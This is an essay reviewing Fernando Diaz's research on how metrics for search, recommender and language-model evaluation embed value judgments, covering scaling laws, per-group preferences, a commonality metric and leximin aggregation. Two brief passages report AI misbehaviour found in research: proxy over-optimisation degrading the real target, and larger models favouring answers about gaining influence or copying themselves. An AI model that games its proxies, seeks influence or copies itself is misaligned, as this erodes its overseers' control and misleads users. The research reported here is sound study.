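# Fernando Diaz on evaluation practice as a basis for AI accountability

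## Why does Diaz treat the choice of a metric as an exercise of power?

Fernando Diaz is a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate search engines, recommender systems and, more recently, language models. Together these are called information access systems, which help people find or receive information as a list of links, a playlist or a written answer, for example. Developers compare them using an evaluation metric, a rule that turns a system's outputs on test data into a number meant to show quality. Diaz's papers often express the view that such a rule contains a judgment about which users and which needs matter. If he is right, whoever picks the rule should have reasons that other people can inspect. This conclusion is an inference from his work, since he seldom uses the word "accountability" when he writes about metrics.

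Diaz has spent most of his career in companies. He held research posts at Yahoo and Microsoft before joining Spotify, where he was director of research from March 2017 to May 2018 and expanded the group from three people to about twenty-five (Diaz, 2026). He then returned to Microsoft to build and lead a group in Montréal on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, which contributed to evaluation and ranking methods in the Bing search engine. He has worked at Google since 2020 and has also been an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University since 2023. He therefore criticises industry practice partly as an insider, with first-hand knowledge of how companies pick their metrics. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024), which both men signed as employees of Google Research, challenges a common justification for ever-larger training datasets. His employer has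 a stake in his conclusions, though the papers are, if anything, awkward for large developers.

### How a test picks a winner

Suppose a company wants to know which of two versions of a search engine, A or B, is better. It samples two queries from its users' traffic. The query "city library opening hours" has one right page, and "statins in people over eighty" has ten relevant documents in the collection. Assessors read the documents and mark the relevant ones. Each version returns ten results per query, and the metric converts each list into a number.

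One common metric, reciprocal rank, is one divided by the position of the first relevant result. Engine A puts a relevant result first for both queries, so it averages 1.0. Engine B's first relevant result is in second place both times, so it averages 0.5, and A wins. Another metric, recall at ten, is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top ten results. Both engines find the library page and score 1 on that query. On the medical query, A finds two of the ten relevant documents and B finds eight, so A averages 0.6, B averages 0.9, and B wins.

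Both calculations are correct. The tests use the same queries, judgments and engines, and differ only in the assumption about the searcher. Reciprocal rank suits a person who will stop looking after finding one good page, while recall suits a doctor who needs to find every relevant study.

*Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) defines a metric μ as a function that takes a request x and a system f and returns a number, μ(x, f). The tester computes that number for every request in the sample, combines the results, nearly always by taking the mean, and ranks the systems. Choosing the mean also has consequences. Research tests follow the same steps on a larger scale. One collection Diaz uses comes from the 2004 round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests organised by the US standards agency NIST. It has 249 queries and 110 runs, each run being the output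 that one system submitted.

The company in the example wanted to know which engine serves its users better, and neither average measures exactly that. Diaz and Madaio describe this gap in terms borrowed from social science measurement theory. The construct is the quality one wants to measure, in this case how good a system really is for a given population doing a given task. They write it μ\*(𝒰, π(𝒟)), where π(𝒟) is a model trained on a dataset 𝒟 and 𝒰 is the population, which might be the staff of one university department or everybody with access to a computer. Observing μ\* directly is impossible or, in easier cases, very expensive. The developer therefore computes μ(U, π(𝒟)), where μ is a formula that can be applied in practice and U is a sample of data from the population. Validity is how well μ captures μ\*. A metric can fall short of its construct because the formula misdescribes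 what people value or because the sample misrepresents the population.

A developer of software that suggests the next words as someone types might measure its usefulness by timing how long people take to write a message, counting their edits, counting the suggestions they accept, or asking them about it afterwards. These are all proxies, some better than others. A person may accept many suggestions and dislike the finished letter. Suggestions that help with a quick message to a friend may not help with a scientific paper, so what counts as useful also depends on the task. Developers often avoid this difficulty by using a general-purpose metric such as accuracy, which is simple and easy to optimise. Diaz and Madaio doubt that accuracy in predicting the next word reveals much about whether a person who asked a question has understood the answer.

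### Why metrics are precarious

Diaz and Madaio call metrics precarious for reasons beyond measurement error. Two metrics may disagree because each has its own errors, even when both follow the construct fairly closely, but they may also disagree because they stand in for different constructs. Two fairness formulas can express rival ideas of fairness, in which case more data will not settle which one to use. A developer who wants to rely on a single metric has to check it against the construct, and then again for other uses, social settings and score ranges. For example, a metric that separates bad systems from passable ones may fail to separate good ones from excellent ones.

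Metrics also become less accurate over time. Media platforms often treat the time people spend on an item as a sign of its relevance to them. Faster connections and devices change how long an item takes to load and display, so the same number of seconds means something different even if people's tastes haven't changed. Users also change their habits, and publishers learn to write clickbait, which produces the behaviour the metric counts and little else.

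Developers need different metrics before and after release. Before release, they test offline, on stored data that annotators have labelled. Offline testing is fast, the data can be reused, and users are not exposed to bad outputs, although Diaz and Madaio point out that annotators still are. After release, developers can test online, on the behaviour of live users. Diaz and Madaio regard behavioural metrics as closer to the construct, the quality that developers want to measure, but these metrics cost more, and a poor system may harm users or drive them away permanently. Companies therefore screen many candidate models offline and test only a few on live users, so a model that the offline metric undervalues may never reach the people who would have preferred it.

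One system can also do several jobs, each with its own construct. A search engine serves both the person looking for the library and the doctor looking for studies. Combining the separate metrics into a single number may not be possible. Diaz and Madaio cite a 2022 result by Skalse and Abate on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It shows that several rewards can be replaced with one only in a limited set of situations.

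Most of this is a review of other people's findings, and a reader could accept every point and still think that a decent metric is good enough in practice. Deviyani and Diaz (2025) test this more directly in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*. They measured the accuracy of metrics for translation, speech recognition and ranking within particular contexts, for instance when the tester cares only about one class of model. Both the metrics' accuracy and how they compared with one another changed from context to context. A developer could therefore pick a metric with a good general record and find that another does better on the comparison at hand. Deviyani and Diaz conclude only that people should validate metrics for the context in which they will use them, so a metric may still work well where somebody has checked it.

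### Metric power

Instability makes it difficult to choose a metric, and the choice becomes a question of power because people act on the number. Diaz and Madaio discuss this in a section on what they call "metric power", also the title of a 2016 book by David Beer that they cite. Researchers use metrics to decide which ideas to pursue, and companies use them to decide which products to build. Engineers tune a model's settings to raise its score. Whole research programmes can grow up around a metric, and the people in them then find it hard to give that metric up.

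Once a number matters this much, people adapt to it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful when people start to aim at it. Diaz and Madaio give the example of schools that used pupils' test scores to judge teachers. Some teachers and administrators responded by teaching to the test, and in the worst cases they altered the scores. The scores had been a proxy for good teaching, a μ for some μ\*, and the pressure to raise them made them a less reliable measure of it. This can happen without human cheating. Diaz and Madaio also cite experiments in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, in which optimising too hard for a proxy made performance on the real target worse.

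How much a metric influences people depends a good deal on where they work. Diaz and Madaio report a 2020 study by Christin of two newsrooms, one in France and one in the United States, that had similar web traffic data but let it shape their editorial decisions in very different ways. *Making Sense of Metrics* (Baym, Bergmann and colleagues, 2021), which Diaz co-wrote as one of eight equal authors, offers a parallel from the music industry, based on a survey and interviews with people who work there. According to the paper, these workers build stories around the numbers to justify their own investments and predictions and to persuade others, rather than trusting metrics blindly or dismissing them.

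These studies fit the thesis that a metric gives an advantage to whoever gets to choose it and explain what it means. They count against the cruder thesis that metrics alone determine what people do. Diaz and Madaio locate the power in metrics and the social settings around them, so saying that the person who chooses the metric exercises power goes slightly beyond their text. But it is hard to see how a company could define success for millions of users, and set its engineers to work on it, without exercising power.

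Diaz has been teaching parts of this argument for years. Chandar, Diaz and St. Thomas (2020) gave a tutorial, *Beyond Accuracy*, at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It covered building metrics from what users expect of a system and how they respond to it. According to the published abstract, accuracy and squared error rest on strong assumptions that often fail when a system serves large numbers of people trying to get something done.

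The following year, a tutorial at the data-mining conference KDD traced the choice of metric back to logging, the decision about which user behaviour a service records. A service can build behavioural metrics only from behaviour it has recorded, so this decision limits what anybody can later count as success. In the tutorial, *Mixed Method Development of Evaluation Metrics*, Chandar and Diaz (2021), with Christine Hosey and Brian St. Thomas, recommended bringing qualitative and quantitative researchers together at each stage, from data collection to the selection of the metric on which managers will base decisions. Diaz's three co-presenters were all practitioners at Spotify.

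Diaz used the word "precarity" in the title of a talk at NTCIR, a conference in Tokyo on the evaluation of information access, *The Principles of Depth, Breadth, and Precarity in Developing Metrics* (Diaz, 2023). In the abstract, he separates depth, a better understanding of what makes a system effective on a familiar class of search problem, from breadth, which extends that understanding to new or neglected ways of seeking information. He connects recent work on fairness, and on preference-based evaluation (judging directly which of two outputs is better, without first scoring each), to a longer tradition of search research. He ends by telling an audience of evaluation researchers about the benefits of regarding their research as brittle.

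### A standard without an enforcer

*Pessimistic Evaluation*, a paper mainly about looking at a system's worst results as well as its average, is the most closely connected with accountability. Diaz notes there that information access systems increasingly face regulation. He argues that if a company grounds its test in clear concepts, regulators and the company's own engineers and policy teams can see which values the test serves and compare them with legal and philosophical principles such as fairness. This argument is plausible but so far untested, because the paper's experiments compare rankings of systems and didn't involve regulators or policy teams.

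In *Rigor in AI*, Diaz and nine co-authors (Olteanu, Blodgett et al., 2025) extend the demand for reasons from the metric to the whole research project. They complain that AI researchers treat rigor as a matter of method alone, meaning correct mathematics, large benchmarks and enough competing systems in the comparison. They distinguish six kinds of rigor.

- Epistemic rigor concerns background knowledge: a system that claims to detect criminality in photographs of faces rests on a discredited theory, and careful statistics cannot rescue it.
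- Normative rigor concerns the values and conventions behind the work, whether a discipline's, an employer's or the researcher's own, which researchers should state openly so that others can debate them.
- Conceptual rigor concerns definitions: researchers have used "hallucination" for nonsense, for factual errors and for content missing from a model's input or training data, and a test for it means little until they specify which.
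- Methodological rigor concerns the methods, including whether a benchmark captures the construct that it is supposed to measure.
- Reporting rigor concerns which findings the researchers present and how: averaging a recommender's results over ratings, over users or over items can lead to contradictory verdicts on which system is best.
- Interpretative rigor concerns the step from findings to claims: a benchmark score may support the claim that a system solves textbook algebra without supporting the claim that it reasons like an expert.

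Several of these return to the gap between μ and μ\*, but the list also covers decisions that people make before they have a metric and after they have a result. A badly chosen construct undermines the metric that depends on it, even if the statistics are sound. The authors consider the objection that all this is only validity under a new name, and reply that a team can measure its construct exactly as defined while the definition itself is in dispute. They answer the complaint that such matters belong to other disciplines by arguing that every project involves choosing a problem and an object, so researchers take a position on these matters whether or not they mean to. They partly follow their own advice on values. A footnote describes the tensions that prompted the paper and lists the authors' disciplines, but it doesn't name their employers, which appear on the title page.

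*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers an alternative to the six-part scheme, dividing rigor into conceptual, epistemic and operational kinds. This is tidier, but it has no separate category for values, which is a serious loss for anyone who wants to hold a developer to account.

Shared standards do not guarantee that researchers explain their choices. Olteanu and colleagues credit TREC's common procedures with reviving search research and influencing the development of web search engines. They also cite a hypothesis by Geiger and colleagues that researchers in fields with settled standards may follow good practice more often but report doing so less often. If so, outsiders would have less to inspect in the fields where practice is best. Olteanu and colleagues do not see reporting every available metric at once as a solution, because it lets researchers avoid explaining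 why any of them is appropriate.

Diaz and his co-authors provide a standard in the form of questions about a test that a developer should be able to answer. Accountability also requires somebody with the right to ask those questions, and some consequence if the answers are poor or never come. These papers set up no such body. Olteanu and colleagues decline to prescribe rigid criteria and offer their six facets as an aid to debate among researchers, policymakers and journalists. A journalist can embarrass a company by asking about its metrics but cannot make it reply. A regulator that could compel a reply would still have to decide for itself which answers were good enough. Separately from Diaz's work, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that six US companies, including Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by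 31 December 2026.

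## Whose preferences does a single score represent?

In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio turn their doubts about metrics on the main argument for building ever-larger AI models. That argument rests on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how far a model's error will fall as developers enlarge the model, its training data or the computing power they spend on it. Kaplan and colleagues made such laws famous with a 2020 study of language models. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, write the basic form as

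E(F) = αF^(−β)

where F is the scale, E(F) is the error at that scale, α sets the initial level of error and β is the rate of improvement. For language models the error is usually cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next.

The exponent is small, so returns diminish. Suppose β is 0.05 and the error starts at 3.00. Ten times as much data reduces the error to 2.67, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 2.38, a smaller gain that takes ten times as much data. In the university lecture *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Chang similarly summarises Kaplan's finding, saying that loss falls in a straight line while size grows exponentially.

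Diaz and Madaio are wrong to say that performance improves "superlinearly" with dataset size, which would mean that each extra document helps more than the last. Their argument doesn't depend on this claim, since it works for any curve that developers read as steady progress. Diminishing returns may even help the argument a little, because if each further gain takes ten times as much data, developers have to gather text from many more people.

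Diaz and Madaio dispute the inference developers draw from the curve. When developers see the metric μ improve on a sample, they infer that the true quality, μ\*, has improved for the whole population. In the more ambitious statements about AI, that population is all of humanity.

### Four steps from bigger data to a misleading score

A score depends on whose data the testers collected, and even a large dataset can leave many people out. Diaz and Madaio cite a 2013 finding that fewer than a fifth of Americans used Twitter, a popular source for studies of society at large. Text gathered from the web leaves out people who rely on radio, people who read and write little, and speakers of languages with few web pages.

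As a sample grows, it includes more groups. Diaz and Madaio describe a product's spread as a series of populations, each containing the last. Early adopters resemble one another, and later users differ from them. Nobody can list all the relevant groups beforehand, because people move, change religions and change jobs, and some communities form only when a political issue brings them together.

These groups may want incompatible things. Diaz and Madaio cite Awad and colleagues, who asked millions of people in 233 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident, and found large differences between cultures. Sambasivan and colleagues found that fairness in India depends on caste and religion, among other things, while popular fairness formulas draw a good deal on US anti-discrimination law. People who label test data also disagree along demographic lines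 about what counts as hate speech.

The last step combines the others. If more data or users bring in more groups, and those groups disagree about what makes a system good, then a single metric becomes more likely to badly misjudge quality for someone as scale grows. Goodhart's law makes this worse, because developers keep optimising the only metric they have.

This differs from ordinary fairness testing, which compares groups on a shared metric. For example, researchers have used that method to show that speech recognition makes more errors for speakers of African-American Language, and everyone involved agrees that errors are bad. Diaz and Madaio are interested in cases where the groups would disagree about what to measure.

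An invented example shows why the usual test would miss such a case. A developer scores a question-answering system by the share of its answers that match a reference answer. After the developer trains the system on more data, its score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 for both group A and group B, so a fairness audit finds no gap. But the members of group B want answers whose sources they can check, and the retrained system gives fewer of those. On group B's own measure, quality has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5. Breaking the shared score down by group, however finely, would not reveal this decline.

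### How much does the argument prove?

*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* is a conceptual paper and reports no new experiments. The last step of its argument is sound as a point about probability. If each group had an independent 5% chance of holding a measure that conflicts with the developer's, the chance of at least one conflict would be 40% with ten groups and 92% with fifty. But each group's own risk would still be 5%. Adding groups makes it more likely that the score misleads about at least one of them, but it doesn't show that any group is worse served than before. A model can improve on every group's own measure at once, and this seems likely for many tasks, since people who disagree about the death penalty may still agree on whether a train timetable is right.

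That points to a gap in the third step. Most of its evidence concerns values in general, such as answers to opinion polls and moral dilemmas. This evidence makes conflict over the quality of an AI system plausible, especially for political, religious or artistic content, but doesn't establish how common such conflict is.

The second step also fits deployed products better than benchmarks. Many scaling studies test every model on the same fixed set of questions, so the number of groups in the test cannot grow. Diaz and Madaio acknowledge that benchmarks have a fixed sample, while a deployed product's sample grows with its number of users, so their argument is mainly about deployment. A version of it also applies to benchmarks, though they don't put it this way. If the test stays fixed while more people use the product, the test represents a shrinking share of the people affected.

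To support the last step, Diaz and Madaio cite several studies in which scale made models worse. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison found that larger models produced more toxic language, Lin, Hilton and Evans found that they answered less truthfully, and Parrish and colleagues found that they were worse at detecting bias. In 2024, Birhane and colleagues found that models trained on a larger set of images were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. The 2021 results come from models several generations old and provide little evidence about current ones. They also concern the size of the model, while the paper's main target is the size of the dataset. All four studies apply one measure to everybody, so they show that bigger is not always better, but not that groups need different measures.

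Some newer work suggests caution about this kind of evidence. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examines 115 problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones under standard prompts. When the prompt demanded a brief answer, the larger models outperformed the smaller ones by 7.7 to 15.9 percentage points, with Llama-3.1-405B rising from 41.5% to 67.2%. An apparent harm of scale can thus result from how the tester asks the question, though this may not explain toxicity or bias. Held and colleagues found that, with more computing power, their models gave slightly more probability to answers that favoured gaining influence or copying themselves, but generally not to answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction.

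### Does a better score carry over to other measures?

The argument assumes that a gain on one measure may not carry over to another. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested a version of this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Using data from an earlier study, they checked whether performance on each of 46 tasks rose predictably as the model's loss on general text fell. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to predict or showed no trend.

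Their second finding is directly relevant to the first step of Diaz and Madaio's argument. To compare two collections of training text, a researcher has to measure the models' loss on a third text. When the third text was web pages, a collection called RedPajama looked better than one called C4 for answering questions in conversation, but the same models gave the opposite ranking when it was computer code.

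Held and colleagues think much of this irregularity comes from poor test design. They changed the scoring of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, to use the probability of the whole answer instead of just its letter. Scale then explained 61% of the variation in loss, up from 28%, and peak accuracy dropped by less than a point. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the problem. Their study also compares tasks, not groups of people, so its 39% figure doesn't estimate how many communities benefit from scale.

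Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, support Diaz and Madaio by criticizing scaling studies for relying almost exclusively on cross-entropy. They propose also measuring how often the correct next word, or piece of a word, is among the model's top predictions. This metric also improves with model size, which weakens Diaz and Madaio's case by showing that two measures can improve together. However, both measures concern predicting the next word, which is very different from asking a community what it values.

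### Do gaps between groups close with scale?

The best evidence on groups comes from Held and colleagues, who trained 255 language models on three different collections of text. They compared a reference group with another group by dividing one error by the other:

G(F) = γF^(Δβ)

Here γ is the initial gap and Δβ is the reference group's rate of improvement minus the other group's. If Δβ is positive, the gap widens as scale increases, even though both groups' errors are falling. For example, if the rates are 0.06 and 0.05, each tenfold increase in scale raises the ratio by about 2.3%.

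For their study of dialects, they used written English from several countries, with US English as the reference. Error fell for every country, but the gaps moved in different directions:

| Variety of English | Change in its gap with US English per tenfold increase in computing power |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Singapore | roughly flat (0 to 0.1%) |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3 to 0.8% |
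| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5 to 0.9% |

On one of the text collections, Nigeria and Singapore started within a point of each other. At the largest scale, Singapore was about 2% behind the United States and Nigeria about 5%. Across ten countries, varieties with more English speakers online tended to improve faster (correlation 0.82 to 0.84). A test at a single scale would have missed these trends.

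This is evidence against the idea that scale evens things out by itself, but it doesn't always support Diaz and Madaio. On the same text collection, academic subjects converged, with the humanities starting 29% behind science and engineering and ending within 5%. Diaz and Madaio mainly worry about larger datasets, but when Held and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and added only data, all the dialects improved together and the gaps stayed the same. The gaps did change with larger models. The data-only experiment used a very small model, so its result may not hold for commercial ones. The dialect samples also come from writers with at least a high-school education, so they probably understate the differences within each country.

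Diaz and Madaio also suggest studying what happens as the evaluation set grows, not only the training set. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) does this for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. As the test sets grew, measured accuracy rose for some African languages, levelled off for others and fell for the rest, with similar patterns in both models. Where it fell, the small test had presumably overstated the model's accuracy, and a developer who relied on it would have thought the model served speakers of that language better than it did.

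Both studies still use one measure for everyone, so they are very good versions of the ordinary fairness test. They do not affect the third step, about incompatible measures.

### Individual rankings of chatbots

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, come closer to that step by letting people's own preferences define quality. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two language models and choose the better answer, and which combines everyone's votes into one ranking. They picked the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had cast at least 25 votes, computed a separate ranking of models for each user, and compared each with the overall ranking.

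They used two standard methods for turning votes into rankings. Elo adjusts two models' ratings after each vote, while Bradley-Terry finds the strengths that best explain all the votes together. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1.

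The data are too sparse to support Gârbacea and colleagues' conclusion that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. The average user asked 59 questions, and the dataset covers 20 models, so each model took part in about six contests per user. Rankings built on so few votes would differ a good deal even if all 115 people had identical tastes. Oddly, the same votes also yield 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by the other. Gârbacea and colleagues take this as a sign that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, but it could equally be more sensitive to noise. Splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the two halves agree would have helped distinguish these explanations.

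One of their results would not come from noise alone. A statistical model given each user's topics and writing style predicted that user's ratings better than the average user's ratings did, cutting the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. This suggests that some of the differences between users are real. However, they measured the improvement on only 18 users and chose the model's design based on its performance on those same 18, which tends to inflate the result.

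No study here runs the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to ask several communities what they want from a system, build a measure for each community, and track all the measures as the model and its data grow. Diaz and Madaio propose something similar, in which affected communities choose the metric on the vertical axis of the scaling curve. They admit that methods for resolving value conflicts, such as town halls and design workshops, were made for far fewer people. They also admit that some communities' values are toxic, so judging a system by each group's own standards could reward it for serving bigots well. Until someone runs such an experiment, a reader can reasonably accept that a rising score doesn't prove progress for everyone and still doubt that systems have become worse for some groups.

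### Commonality: a score for a whole public

Diaz has also tried to build a metric for how well recommendations serve the public as a whole, rather than each user separately. He worked with Georgina Born, a social scientist who has studied the BBC for over two decades, and Andres Ferraro, a computer scientist who works on music recommendation. Recommender systems usually aim at personalisation, giving each user what that user will like. The group instead took its values from public service broadcasters, which try to give a whole society some shared experience of varied culture. The group calls this quality commonality.

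Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, define it as the probability that every user becomes familiar with a chosen category, such as films by women or films from West Africa. The calculation starts with one user's list of recommendations. Down to any position k in the list, the formula finds the share of all the category's items that the user has passed. Users stop at different points, so it averages these shares, weighting position k by the chance of stopping there, (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), where a higher γ means a more patient user. The result is that user's familiarity with the category. Multiplying the familiarity of all users gives the commonality of the system:

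C = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of user m

Multiplying users' familiarity makes this a measure of a public. In an invented example with two users, one system gives both a familiarity of 0.5, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both systems, but the products are 0.25 and 0.09. An enthusiast who sees every West African film cannot make up for a neighbour who sees almost none, and a single user at zero makes the whole score zero.

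The 2022 experiment compared more than twenty recommendation methods using about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people. Methods that ranked higher on a standard measure of usefulness tended to rank lower on commonality, with a correlation of −0.45 between the two rankings. The method that best predicted people's tastes had very low commonality. Recommending films at random scored much higher on commonality, because a random system shows everybody a few West African films, while a personalised one shows them mainly to people who already watch them. A company that selects systems for usefulness alone would therefore tend to choose ones that give people less shared experience.

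That result proved less general in later work. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) added music and books. Because one category with a large value could dominate the average, it instead ranked the systems within each category and added up the ranks. The correlation between commonality and usefulness became −0.21 for films, 0.07 for books and 0.45 for music. So in music the more useful systems also tended to have higher commonality, and for films combining the categories differently had halved the apparent conflict. Diaz's own metric illustrates his point that such choices affect evaluation results.

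The later paper also reports that commonality correlates strongly, at 0.73 to 0.85, with an existing measure of how varied each list is. Ferraro and colleagues argue that the two measures differ because the older one captures average exposure, while commonality captures exposure for everyone at once. They also show that developers can raise commonality by mixing promoted items into personalised film lists, with a gradual decline in usefulness.

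It is unclear whether a higher commonality score benefits a society. Ferraro and colleagues say they have no later outcome against which to validate the metric, so its validity rests on the theory behind it. In *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content*, an essay for an April 2023 symposium in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Amplification and Society* project, Born and Diaz identify another gap in the metric. They hold that a public consists of people who know that they are sharing something. A music service could play the same song to a million listeners, present it to each as a personal choice, and score well on commonality without creating that awareness.

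### Who chooses the categories?

Somebody has to decide which categories everyone should encounter before the formula can be applied. Born, Diaz and Ferraro would give this decision to human editors. The editors would draw on, and answer to, what the researchers call value communities, groups of people who know and care about a kind of music, film or writing. Statistical methods could pick out neglected categories automatically, but the researchers worry that these methods would promote whatever is rare, whether or not it serves cultural diversity. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments used no editors and that they chose the categories themselves, mostly by gender, region and independent production.

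Born and Diaz defend the editor's role by arguing that people's preferences develop through what they encounter. Recommender systems treat those preferences as complete and try to match them, but any system that selects music for millions is already shaping their taste. If so, relying only on past clicks is also a choice, and nobody has defended it in public. Their example is the BBC's pop station, Radio 1, which in the later 1990s asked what justified its existence among so many commercial rivals. It settled on new music and unfamiliar genres, guided but not dictated by audience research.

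This is a good reply to the idea that personalisation is neutral, but a weaker reason to trust any particular editor. Lovers of West African film can judge well which films deserve attention, but they aren't the people who will receive the recommendations, and they have an interest in the result. The formula counts whether users came across the items, not whether they wanted to. Someone who would rather just watch crime thrillers lowers the score and has no say in it, which is in some tension with the complaint in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* about imposing one group's values on everyone else.

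The BBC has at least a partial answer because the public funds it and an outside regulator oversees it. A streaming company could adopt the commonality metric, appoint its own editors, and dismiss them if subscriptions fell.

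## Who is left out when results are averaged?

Unlike the commonality metric, most tests of search engines and recommenders average results across people, so good results for some can make up for bad results for others. In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz argues that testers who report only the average adopt the moral position of average utilitarianism, usually without saying so. This position prefers the outcome with the higher average benefit. Diaz thinks it can be reasonable, for example when a company's revenue rises with its users' satisfaction. But an average reflects what a randomly chosen user can expect, so a group that sends most of the queries can dominate the result.

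Librarians' professional codes of ethics often include equal access to information, and Diaz cites the information scientist Johannes Britz, who proposed judging information services by how well they treat the people they serve worst. Britz took this from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing between arrangements without knowing their own place in them would choose the one whose worst place is best. Diaz calls this the difference principle and turns it into a rule known as maximin, under which the better of two systems is the one with the higher minimum score.

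Suppose one system scores 1, 0 and 0 for three users, and another scores 0.3 for each. The first has the higher average, 0.33 against 0.30, even though it fails two of the three users. Comparing the lowest scores instead would favor the second system, 0.3 to 0.

### From the minimum to leximin

Maximin, which compares systems by their lowest score, can miss improvements for other users. Suppose two systems score [1, 0.9, 0.1] and [1, 0.8, 0.1] for the same three users. The first system is better for the second user and equal for the other two, but maximin declares a tie because both minimums are 0.1. It therefore violates the Pareto property, which requires a rule to prefer a system that is better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

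Ties are also common in practice, because most systems fail completely on some query. In a 2021 TREC task on ranking short passages, 83% of the runs tied on their minimum score.

Diaz's solution is leximin, which he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. To compare two systems, the tester sorts each system's scores and compares their lowest scores. If these differ, the system with the higher score wins. If they are equal, the tester compares the second-lowest scores, and so on. In the example, the lowest scores tie at 0.1 and the next are 0.9 and 0.8, so the first system wins.

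Leximin satisfies the difference principle because it ranks the system with the higher minimum score above the other whenever their minimums differ. It satisfies the Pareto property because raising one score and lowering none cannot reduce any entry in the sorted list, so the first entry that differs must be higher for the improved system.

Of the eight rules that Diaz compares, only leximin both gives priority to the worst-off and counts any improvement that harms no one as a gain. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalises low values but still ranks [1, 0.9, 0.1] above [0.25, 0.25, 0.25]. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, ranks [0.5, 0.5, 0.5] above [0.6, 0.5, 0.5], and so treats a harmless improvement as a defect.

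### How often does the verdict change?

Diaz applied several of these rules to 24 TREC test sets and three sets of recommendations, for films, books and beer. On the 2004 TREC collection, 54 of the 110 runs tied when ranked by the minimum, but only two tied under leximin. The correlation between the leximin ranking and the ranking by average was 0.47.

This figure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 when both rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 when they disagree on half the pairs. At 0.47 they disagree on about 26%. There are 5,995 possible pairs among 110 runs, so a tester who switched from the average to leximin would reverse the verdict on nearly 1,600 of them. The amount of disagreement varies a good deal between test sets:

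| Test set | Systems | Correlation of leximin with the average | Approximate share of pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC web documents, 2021 | 66 | 0.21 | 40% |
| TREC 2004 collection | 110 | 0.47 | 26% |
| MovieLens (films) | 21 | 0.68 | 16% |
| LibraryThing (books) | 21 | 0.91 | 4% |

On LibraryThing, even ranking systems by their best results produced an order that correlated 0.84 with leximin's. The better systems there seem to have been better for nearly everyone, so the choice of rule made little difference.

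A low correlation shows that leximin measures something other than the average, but not that its ranking is right. Diaz acknowledges that a tester can often check a metric for one person's results against that person's preferences, but usually has no such check for a rule that combines many people's results, and so has to justify the rule with an argument about values.

Leximin can also behave much like a simple count. When systems score zero on many queries, leximin ranks the one with fewer zeros higher, regardless of the other scores. On the 2004 collection, with a metric that covered only the top ten results, leximin's ranking correlated 0.99 with a count of the queries for which a system found anything relevant in those ten. The count left 95 runs tied, so leximin's main contribution was to separate them. If a metric can only be 0 or 1, leximin and the average always rank systems the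 same way.

### One bad query

The obvious objection to leximin is that a single query can decide the comparison. Suppose that system A scores 0.9 on 248 queries and 0.01 on the last one, while system B scores 0.02 on all 249. Leximin ranks B first. If A's one bad score is due to an assessor who overlooked a relevant page, a labelling error has decided the ranking. Even with perfect labels, few people would want to use B. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi raised this problem in the 1970s. As *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) summarises it, strict maximin favours a tiny gain for the worst-off even when it means large losses for others.

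Diaz offers a smoothed version. Instead of comparing single scores, the tester compares the averages of the k lowest scores and moves up one place if they are equal. With k set to 1 this is ordinary leximin, and with k equal to the number of queries it is the ordinary average. If k is 10, A beats B by 0.81 to 0.02. Smoothing reduces the influence of a single unusual query, but somebody has to choose k, the number of worst results to count, and that is the kind of value judgment Diaz wants people to make openly.

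The average of a sample estimates the population average, and standard tests indicate how far to trust a difference between two systems. A minimum is harder to treat statistically because adding queries to the sample can lower it but never raise it. Diaz concedes that leximin is not statistical by definition and describes smoothing as a way to begin exploring the problem. He recommends reporting leximin alongside the average. That is hard to object to, but when the two measures disagree, a developer still has to choose a system.

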